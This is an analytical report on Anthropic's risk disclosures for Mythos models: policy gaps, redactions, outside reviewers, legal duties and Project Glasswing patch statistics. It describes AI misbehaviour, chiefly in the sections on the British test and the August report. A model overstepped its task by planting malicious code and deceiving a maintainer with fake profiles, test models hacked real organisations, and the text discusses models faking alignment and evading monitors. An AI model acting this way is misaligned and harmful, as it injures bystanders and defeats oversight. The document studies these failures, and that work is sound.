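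The two headline findings are therefore consistent. But part of the extra risk comes from how Anthropic chose to use the model, and the company could have reduced it by giving the model less access. More generally, Anthropic concludes that a much more capable model that behaved exactly as well as Mythos Preview would probably be riskier. Safeguards therefore have to improve faster than they have so far, and Anthropic considers success "far from guaranteed".

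### Errors that Anthropic admitted

Anthropic reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The most important training error was a technical fault that exposed the model's private reasoning to the scoring software in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic normally keeps the two apart because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out whatever looks bad, which would give monitors less to find. The fault also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know how much it affected Mythos Preview.

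In the system card, Anthropic adds that late in its evaluations it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and overestimating how far it could trust their written reasoning. Some of the isolated environments in which the model trains may also have had faulty settings that would let a capable model escape. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how much risk the model posed when it first gave its own staff access.

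The company considers these errors tolerable given the model's current abilities, but says more capable models would need a higher standard of rigour. It deserves credit for publishing the errors, but the training fault and the evaluation oversights could both make a model look safer than it is, so they are a reason to trust the "very low" verdict somewhat less.

### Why the report does not explain the restriction

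The update leaves out cyberattacks because they are intentional misuse. The system card covers the model's cyber skills, but its summary of catastrophic risks gives Anthropic's conclusions on only four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up research.

Those four dangers match the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which was in force that April. A model could be better at hacking than any person without crossing any of them. Anthropic stated in the footnote that the restriction did not stem from the policy, which makes sense because the policy had no rule about cyber skills that could have required it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no cyber threshold either.

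The omission follows from the policy's strict definition of a catastrophe as a threat to human survival or global stability, which a ransomware attack on a hospital does not meet. But in June Anthropic told the public that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, evidently using the word more loosely. Its main policy on danger therefore did not cover the danger it took most seriously in practice. A company can take precautions without a written rule, but it can then also drop them without violating its policy.

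In the update, Anthropic set aside every risk pathway that depends on use outside the company, because the model was not on general release. Use by about 50 partners, all limited to cybersecurity work, posed less risk than a general release would have.

When Fable 5 went on general release in June, Anthropic assessed two pathways that it had left out in April. In one, the model undermines research at other large AI developers, and in the other it undermines decisions in major governments. These pathways were already possible in April, because organisations of both kinds, such as Google and the National Security Agency, had Mythos Preview. Anthropic had left them out because outside use was limited.

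The "very low" verdict therefore applied only to a limited release, and did not show that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been safe. In the system card, however, Anthropic thought the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons would remain low even if everyone had the model, though with substantial uncertainty.

### What a partner could learn about its own exposure

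A bank might let Mythos Preview search its payment software for flaws overnight and test the repairs. The update gives the bank a very useful warning that the model may do something drastic when it gets stuck. Anthropic thinks an extreme case could leave a permanent security weakness. The bank should therefore give the model as few permissions as possible, keep it away from anything staff cannot restore, and have somebody review its changes.

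The ratings are much less useful to the bank. Hidden weaknesses in code are an obvious worry for any partner, and that pathway has three moderate factors, the best set among the six pathways. But two of the three are Anthropic's own monitoring with code review and its own security tools. A partner with poor code review cannot use Anthropic's. The automated monitoring Anthropic describes covers its own staff. For outside users, Anthropic says only that it often learns of strange behaviour through thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts.

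Even the evidence about the model's behaviour may not fully apply to partners' use. Anthropic relies heavily on how the model behaved while its own staff used it for their work. It says most of the remaining risk of unnoticed bad behaviour would come from a change in how people use the model, such as new software around it that brings out behaviour nobody has seen before. Using the model on a bank's old payment system, with its own tools and odd permissions, is such a change. The 0.0002% figure comes from work at an AI company, so the rate for a bank's security work could be higher or lower.

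Anthropic had already shared earlier versions of the model, which caused the severe incidents, with some external pilot users. Those users faced more risk than the April partners did, and Anthropic does not describe what happened during the pilots.

A partner can learn from the public report what kind of failure to expect, but not how often it would happen or how much damage it would do in the partner's own systems. Anthropic may have told partners more in private.

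### Risk reports, updates and system cards

Under version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic publishes three kinds of risk document that are easy to confuse. The table reflects the rules in force in April.

| | Full risk report | Update on one model | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Every three to six months | When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model adds significant risk | With each major model release |
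| What it covers | All public models, and internal models that add significant risk | How one model changes the earlier analysis | One model's abilities, behaviour and safety tests |
| Must it justify the risks by the benefits? | Yes | No | No |
| Examples from 2026 | February and August reports | *Alignment Risk Update* (April) | Mythos Preview's system card (April) |

An update need not be a separate document. In June Anthropic put the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside their system card.

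The April update built on Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), in which Opus 4.6 was the most capable model. In the system card, Anthropic says it published an update because of the rule for released models. It is debatable whether giving 50 organisations access counts as public deployment. If it does not, the 30-day rule for internal models could have applied, which matters for a later dispute over the timing of publication.

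The April update did not have to discuss benefits. This matters for a limited release because Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing was that the benefit to defenders outweighed the danger of releasing the model at all. A full report would have had to explain why the benefits justified the risks. The update does not, so readers have to piece that argument together from Anthropic's other publications.

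A full report can also disclose information unrelated to a new model. Anthropic must either keep its safeguards as it has described them or report noteworthy changes. As a result, it disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". The 186-page document reveals an internal model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

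Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, give final approval to each full report and decide whether to go ahead with a model. The board normally receives the report afterwards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the transparency that risk reports add but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

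In April, version 3.1 of the rules required an update when a public model was significantly more capable than those in the last full report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in a system card. A public model much better than Opus 4.6 but weaker than Mythos Preview would have required an update under the April rule, but it does not under the current one, because Anthropic has already analysed Mythos Preview. This avoids repetition, but it also means that publishing an analysis of a restricted model can remove the requirement to publish one for a later public model.

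### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed some text because it could help people misuse the model, and some because it was commercially sensitive and, in the company's view, of too little benefit to the public. Thirteen footnotes mark redactions, twelve for intellectual property and one for public safety. The redactions are in passages on training, monitoring, security and the checks on training data, among others.

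Hiding details of the monitoring's weak points is sensible because future models could learn about them from training data. Anthropic gives this reason in the text, but the footnote at the end of the passage cites intellectual property.

Other cuts make the argument harder to check. For example, Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would struggle to carry out complicated harm in secret, because it is much better at hard problems when it writes out its reasoning, where monitors can read it. The public version has a redaction after the sentence comparing the model's mathematical ability with and without written reasoning, and it gives no figures for the gap, so readers can't check Anthropic's claim that the gap is large.

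Technical employees and an internal team that looks for weaknesses in the argument could read the redacted text. Version 3.1 requires a full outside review only if a report both omits information that readers need to judge its conclusions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. Version 3.1 therefore did not require a full outside review, but Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers.

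## Who checks the risk report, and has it held up?

Anthropic writes and approves its own risk reports, and in April few people outside the company could check its report on Mythos Preview. Since then, a nonprofit evaluator has twice disputed the company's conclusions about AI-driven research, and British government testers have seen a later Mythos model attack a real software project. Nobody has shown that the April rating of "very low" risk was wrong, but some researchers doubt that Anthropic's tests could justify it, and in August the company raised its rating to "low".

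### Was the April update late?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February until 1 April, has two rules that might have required an update before 7 April. One requires an update when Anthropic "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model, and the other requires one within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model could pose significant extra risk.

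When the update appeared, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks. Anthropic says in the update that it had since released the model to a small set of external customers through a limited research programme. Some launch partners had used the model for weeks before the announcement.

The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this early access broke the policy. Anthropic cited the rule on released models in the system card, so it seems to have treated a release to about 50 organisations as a public deployment. If 50 approved organisations count as the public, it is hard to see why the first few did not. If they did, the duty to publish would have arisen weeks earlier. The essay adds that the launch partners were close to the worst possible places to try out a model that might be misaligned, because so much of the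 internet depends on their software.

If "publicly deploy" means releasing a model to the general public, the policy has a gap. It has rules for public models and for internal ones, but none for a model that a developer gives to outside organisations but not to the public. The public has never had Mythos Preview, so on that reading the rule did not apply in April, and Anthropic published the update without having to. The passage in the system card could be left over from an earlier plan for a general release, although that is only a guess.

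The essay's argument is the stronger one, because Anthropic itself cited the rule. The policy does not distinguish between testing a model and deploying it. That distinction is reasonable, though, and the company's best defence would be that the early customers were testing the model.

The charge under the 30-day rule is weaker. If Anthropic determined on 24 February that the internal model posed significant extra risk, it missed its late-March deadline by nearly two weeks. If it made the determination after about 8 March, it published on time, and if it never made one, it had no deadline. The policy does not say when Anthropic has to decide, so a company could delay publication by delaying the decision.

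It is also unclear whether the 30-day rule applied to the model. Anthropic rated its misalignment risk higher than that of earlier models, and admitted it had not known how much risk the model posed when staff first got it. That sounds like significant extra risk, but Anthropic could answer that a "very low" risk is not significant even if it has risen. The rule also counts only risks connected with the policy's capability thresholds. This limit probably doesn't help Anthropic much, because one threshold concerns AI systems with the opportunity to sabotage an important organisation, which is the subject of the April update. The essay's author thinks Anthropic could plausibly defend itself on the 30-day rule, and considers the early release to partners the more serious problem.

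Some readers also noticed that Anthropic opened Mythos to its staff on the day version 3.0 took effect, which appears to be the day its first full risk report came out. A full report must cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, but the February report treated Opus 4.6 as the most capable model. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date to keep Mythos out of the report, and opening the model to staff a day later would have done that more cleanly.

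Anthropic has since revised these rules, but version 3.4 still doesn't define "publicly deploy" or set a deadline for the determination. One sentence on each would fix this. Roughly once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could settle the dispute about April, but the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

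The delay probably made little difference to the risk of a catastrophe. But it meant the earliest customers used the model before Anthropic publicly warned that the model might do something drastic when it got stuck, although the company may have told them privately. The essay treats the episode mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. That seems right, because deciding what counts as public is much easier than some of the decisions the policy will require later.

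### How much can an alignment assessment prove?

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, challenged the update's reasoning. In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It argued that its assessment would probably have caught coherent misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues harmful goals of its own. Redwood replied that current assessments do not strongly support that conclusion. It doesn't think Mythos Preview was dangerous, but it says little depended on the assessment because a model at this level was unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

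Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance before testing that a new model is coherently misaligned, and that a well-behaved model always passes the assessment. If the assessment misses half of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1%. If it misses one in 20, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.1%. Both results sound low, but the first is low almost entirely because the starting assumption was low.

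That assumption will get harder to defend as models improve. If the chance before testing were 20%, passing the weaker assessment would lower it only to about 11%, while passing the stronger one would lower it to about 1.2%. An assessment that was good enough for Mythos Preview might therefore be far too weak for a later model, and a developer that didn't know how often its tests fail would not notice.

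Anthropic has limited evidence of how often they fail. It deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and found that small changes to its normal training did not easily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But that work used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence. It also has not measured how well it screens training tasks for faults. The screening found many faulty tasks but missed some, and the model trained on those.

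Anthropic also concedes that a misaligned model could, in principle, behave well for many months to avoid being caught, even after a public release. Its good record would then be no evidence that it was aligned. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, because a less skilled model would have slipped up along the way. This argument is sensible when progress is gradual, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

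Outside tests help a little, because an outside tester has less reason than Anthropic to want a good result. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview by simulating safety research inside an AI company and watching for sabotage. It tested Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the same way. But AISI worked with Anthropic on the project, and an outside tester can't do much about a model that recognises a simulation.

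Public criticism also improved the April update. Anthropic had originally written that it saw an achievable path to keeping risks low, and the wording seemed to cover future risks in general. One critic objected that no company had such a path if AI advanced as fast as Anthropic expected. The critic's standard was a better than 10% chance of keeping the existential risk that Anthropic imposes below 2%. On 10 April Anthropic narrowed the sentence to the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview. It also clarified that its adversarial testing of the monitoring during training had covered one key component rather than the whole system. Neither change altered the report's verdict, but both removed reassurance that the evidence did not support.

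### The August risk report

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, based on the company's models and practices up to 15 July. It again does not include cyberattacks by people who misuse a model among the main threats. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

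The report makes the argument about misalignment more explicit than the April update did. It divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists (*p*), times the harm it would be expected to cause (*h*), times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent (*u*). The total risk is the sum of these three products.

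In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the report claim by claim and points out that this formula is true by definition. It is useful for seeing which estimate matters, but Anthropic has no good way to measure most of the inputs and describes them in words. The report relies most on the claim that current models are bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic concedes that if this is false, many of its other claims fail.

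Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. It does not define the boundary between the two, so readers cannot tell how much confidence it lost. The new rating also covers Mythos 5 and the stronger internal Model 2, so it does not prove that the April rating for Mythos Preview was mistaken.

Some details in the report make its arguments less convincing. Anthropic says it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. But it did not notice when models in its cybersecurity tests got unintended access to the internet and hacked real organisations. It found three such incidents only later, when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

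Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. One monitor reads most of the reasoning and answers that the models produce for staff. A second monitor also reads the requests, but it checks only a quarter of the exchanges in which a common coding tool might do something with real consequences. A further stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off, and that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps.

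An outside evaluator who attacked the monitoring found several new weaknesses, but as thezvi notes, the ones Anthropic already knew about were more severe.

The August report also retroactively raises Anthropic's February risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". The same section covers the missing filters on contractor chats that The Next Web reported. Readers in February had no way to know about this gap, and the people who wrote the February report apparently didn't know about it either.

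Even so, the report is evidence that the reporting requirement works. Anthropic described several embarrassing mistakes that outsiders would probably never have discovered, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The blogger was sceptical of risk reports at first but now welcomes them. He or she still found some of the safety arguments weaker than expected and leans towards a rating of "medium".

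### Did Anthropic underestimate how fast AI was speeding up research?

Anthropic's policy treats very fast AI-driven research as a danger in itself, because safety work and governments might not keep up. The company counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one. If computing power and better methods together normally improve the inputs to AI ninefold in a year, the doubled rate would improve them 81-fold.

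In August Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. Part of its evidence was a test in which models had to find the root cause of problems its researchers had already solved. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

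METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed an earlier version of this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed in February that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR did not find that the risk was high, and its criticism does not apply to Mythos Preview.

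In its review of the August report, METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

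Part of the difference may be timing, since the August report covered the period up to 15 July and METR's estimate was for October. But on 10 November, less than three months after the August judgement, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

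None of this directly contradicts the April update, which did not assess the speed of research. But when METR examined Anthropic's self-assessments with inside information, it found both full reports lacking on that subject, and in November it said Anthropic had erred toward reassurance.

### The British test in July

The clearest case of a Mythos model causing trouble outside Anthropic came from a cybersecurity test that the AI Security Institute ran in July. The institute gave agents running on Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, summarises the institute's 4 August disclosure. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub to help it solve the test. It then created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the project's maintainer.

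The institute said that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had acted as it did. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against the explanation that the model took everything for a simulation. When the institute asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but also said more often that they were being tested.

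The most useful finding is that the model's answers differed from its actions. A developer that only asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was wrong would often have got the right answer but learned little about how the model would behave in the middle of a task. The result for newer models is encouraging but ambiguous, because they may give more weight to strangers' interests or may just be better at recognising tests.

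Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behaviour as severe overreach as well as dishonesty.

The incident partly matches what Anthropic wrote in April. Anthropic had warned that Mythos Preview sometimes got around obstacles in harmful ways to finish a task, and Mythos 5 also attacked to finish a task. But Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview usually broke rules openly, whereas Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a volunteer.

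The incident also exposes a gap in the April update, which left out every risk pathway that depends on use outside Anthropic. The institute is the kind of careful, expert organisation that a developer would choose for a limited release, yet its agent attacked a bystander who had not agreed to the test and was not a customer of anyone involved. Vetting users does not protect such people if the model does things its users did not intend.

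However, the test does not show how often this would happen in normal use. The institute had given Mythos 5 a hacking task, which makes an attack much more likely than an ordinary coding job would. The public uses the model through Fable, where active classifiers should block this kind of work. The test also does not show that Mythos Preview would have done the same, since Mythos 5 was a later model.

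An approved red team is in a more similar position, since Anthropic loosens the cyber safeguards for it and expects it to carry out attacks. But the team must limit which outside systems its machines can reach. The British test is a strong reason to enforce that rule rather than just ask partners to attest that they follow it.

### Who can read the full report?

Anthropic promised to give external reviewers the redacted text of the April update and said it would ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. It did not name the reviewers or promise to publish their comments. According to the system card, updates generally go through the same internal process as full risk reports. However, the policy's section on external review mentions only full reports, so it may not apply to the April update.

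In March, METR (2026) set a good precedent by publishing a review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had given it an unredacted copy and other material. Anthropic then sent METR a revised version, which METR also reviewed. Its later review of the February risk report was similar, and METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public text. Critics who can see only the published version can point out a weak argument, but they can't tell whether the unpublished evidence would repair it.

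Anthropic's policy sets rules for a full external review. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous AI can mislead, and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic staff. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise both the report and the company's behaviour, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

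At first Anthropic chose the reviewers after consulting its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run. Since 29 April, the trust has had to approve the reviewers, and it can ask for an external review even when the policy does not require one. According to thezvi, the trust did not use that power for the August report. That looks like a missed opportunity, given what METR later found.

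A review may soon be required, because Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. It can still avoid one if none of its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board and the trust considers the redactions significant. That judgment would be hard to justify after METR's November assessment, from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

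Employees are another check. Until July, Anthropic had to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it has to show it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few cuts. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company may not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. They have much better information than any outsider, but they also have careers at Anthropic to think about, and many presumably own shares in it.

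Congress has found it harder to get answers. Rep. Casar asked Anthropic in August about the real organisations its models had hacked during tests. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones, what the models' written reasoning showed, and how one model had tried to obtain money. A letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply, so Anthropic could decide how much to disclose.

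### Evaluators inside the company

In a more ambitious arrangement, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*). This should help with a basic weakness of document review, where reviewers mostly learn what the company thought to include. Somebody inside can notice what is missing, such as a test nobody ran or a filter nobody switched on.

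Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its finding that the rate of progress had doubled, along with criticism of Anthropic's August report that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. This is good evidence that METR has some independence.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, while METR is there by agreement. Six people also cannot watch everything in a company where AI agents do much of the work. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

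OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

In April, an evaluator of this kind could have recorded three things that outsiders are still guessing about: when the first partners got the model, whether Anthropic considered this a public deployment, and what Anthropic decided about the 30-day rule.

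### Does a limited release trigger legal duties?

Anthropic's policy leaves open whether a limited release counts as deployment. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, it does, unless the release is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, not necessarily the general public, to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

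A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In it, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The release on 7 April would have triggered this requirement because the purpose of Project Glasswing was to find flaws in partners' software, not to evaluate Mythos Preview. The system card and the update, both published that day, contain much of the required information.

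It is less clear whether the law required a report for the earlier access. The exception applies if the first customers were mainly testing the model for Anthropic, but if they were mainly securing their own systems, a report was due when they started using it. This is nearly the same dispute as the one over the RSP, but it depends on a fact that an investigator could establish.

California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries partly cover the weeks before a release, but the public does not see them. The law's threshold for catastrophe is lower than Anthropic's: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs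 the model step by step might fall outside that definition, so the law may not fully cover the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, so neither applied in April. New York's legislators revised their law to follow California's closely, and it very probably treats a limited release the same way. Illinois will also require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. The audit requirement applies to the company every year, not to each release, so a developer could not avoid it by releasing its best model only to partners.

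The European Union's AI Act applies when a company supplies a general-purpose model for use on the EU market as part of its business, even free of charge. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a release to a single European power company would count, but a release only to American customers might not. All the launch partners that Anthropic named in April were American, but many of them operate in Europe, so it was debatable then whether the Act applied. Adding any partner in the EU would have made it clearly apply.

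The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, explains how to do this. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model and normally have to bring in outside evaluators. They must always assess the risk of cyberattacks, and in that respect the code suits Mythos Preview better than Anthropic's own policy does. However, the full report is not made public.

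| | In force | Does a limited release trigger disclosure? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, unless it is mainly for development or evaluation | None required, but large developers must describe any |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Very probably, on similar terms | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Probably, since the law is similar | Annual audit from 2028 |
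| EU, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Yes, to the AI Office, if the developer supplies the model in the EU | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

The laws are weaker on incidents like the British test. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But California's definition mostly requires that death, injury or a catastrophe has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer on GitHub and nobody got hurt, so Anthropic probably didn't have to report it.

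## Did early access make critical software safer?

Early access almost certainly made some of the partners' own products safer, but nobody has shown that it reduced attacks on critical infrastructure. Repairs to open-source software have been slow. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic wrote in October that Project Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

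Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has confirmed it, the code's maintainers have released a patch, and users have installed the patch. Most of the published figures cover only the early steps.

### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

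Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get fixes without doing anything. Cloudflare can likewise fix its own servers without waiting for its customers. Early access works best in companies like these, which control every step from finding a flaw to installing the fix.

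In October, Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 up to October (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 of these had been rated serious so far. The 129,000 is not comparable with May's 10,000, because it includes minor flaws and comes from a period when the programme had grown to about 200 partners.

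Anthropic based the October figures on a survey that only some partners answered, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is a guess about the partners who did not answer. They may have found just as much, or they may not have answered because they had little to report.

Neither announcement gives the total number of flaws the partners fixed. In April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the flaws that had been repaired. The May update met that deadline but gave a repair count for only one partner, Mozilla. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but the total number of repairs would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

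### The open-source figures in May

Anthropic has been more open about its own scans of open-source software. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those rated serious. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

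Reviewers had not yet checked 4,450 of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious, so the figures from 6,202 down to 75 don't follow one group of flaws through successive stages. Of the flaws that reviewers did check, 62.4% were real and serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were real and serious. This assumes that the checked flaws were typical of the rest, but Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings, so the unchecked flaws may be less serious.

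Anthropic also sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. The model rated 175 of those reports as serious, and these are included in the 530.

Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to go to maintainers. Together with the 530 already sent, that makes 1,357, which is more than the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed as serious, so the counts do not form a single funnel. The unchecked reports explain most of the difference. The rest may be flaws that the model had rated as minor and a reviewer or maintainer had upgraded.

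The most useful comparison is between the 530 serious flaws that maintainers knew about and the 75 they had patched, or 14%.

### Why patches lag behind reports

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. First, many reports were recent, and its disclosure policy normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to search for those fixes and probably misses some. Third, Anthropic admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

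A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who receives ten such reports at once cannot fix them all in two weeks, especially on top of the many worthless AI-written reports that other people send. Some maintainers therefore asked Anthropic to slow down. The request is reasonable because a rushed patch can break the software or leave part of the flaw open, and unread reports don't make the software safer. Using AI to write the patches only partly solves the problem, because those patches can introduce new security risks, according to The Hacker News.

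But waiting is also risky, because attackers may find the same flaw independently, as other defenders have. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed Anthropic's disclosures since April. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), mentions an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

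Companies that scan their own code have patched flaws much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic says this was largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. Still, it suggests that having staff who can change the code matters more than having the best model.

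### The count in November

Anthropic now tracks its open-source work on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) posted the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November. Both sets of figures cover flaws of every severity, so the May column shows 97 patches rather than 75.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
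|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers have made progress, but the reports are no longer recent enough to explain most of the delay. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must be for later reports. On the other hand, the dashboard misses some unannounced repairs, and some early reports were duplicates.

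The backlog has also grown. Garrity estimated in June that, at its pace until then, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out everything it had found. Since then, Anthropic's models have flagged nearly 15,000 more possible flaws, and Anthropic has sent out about 3,500.

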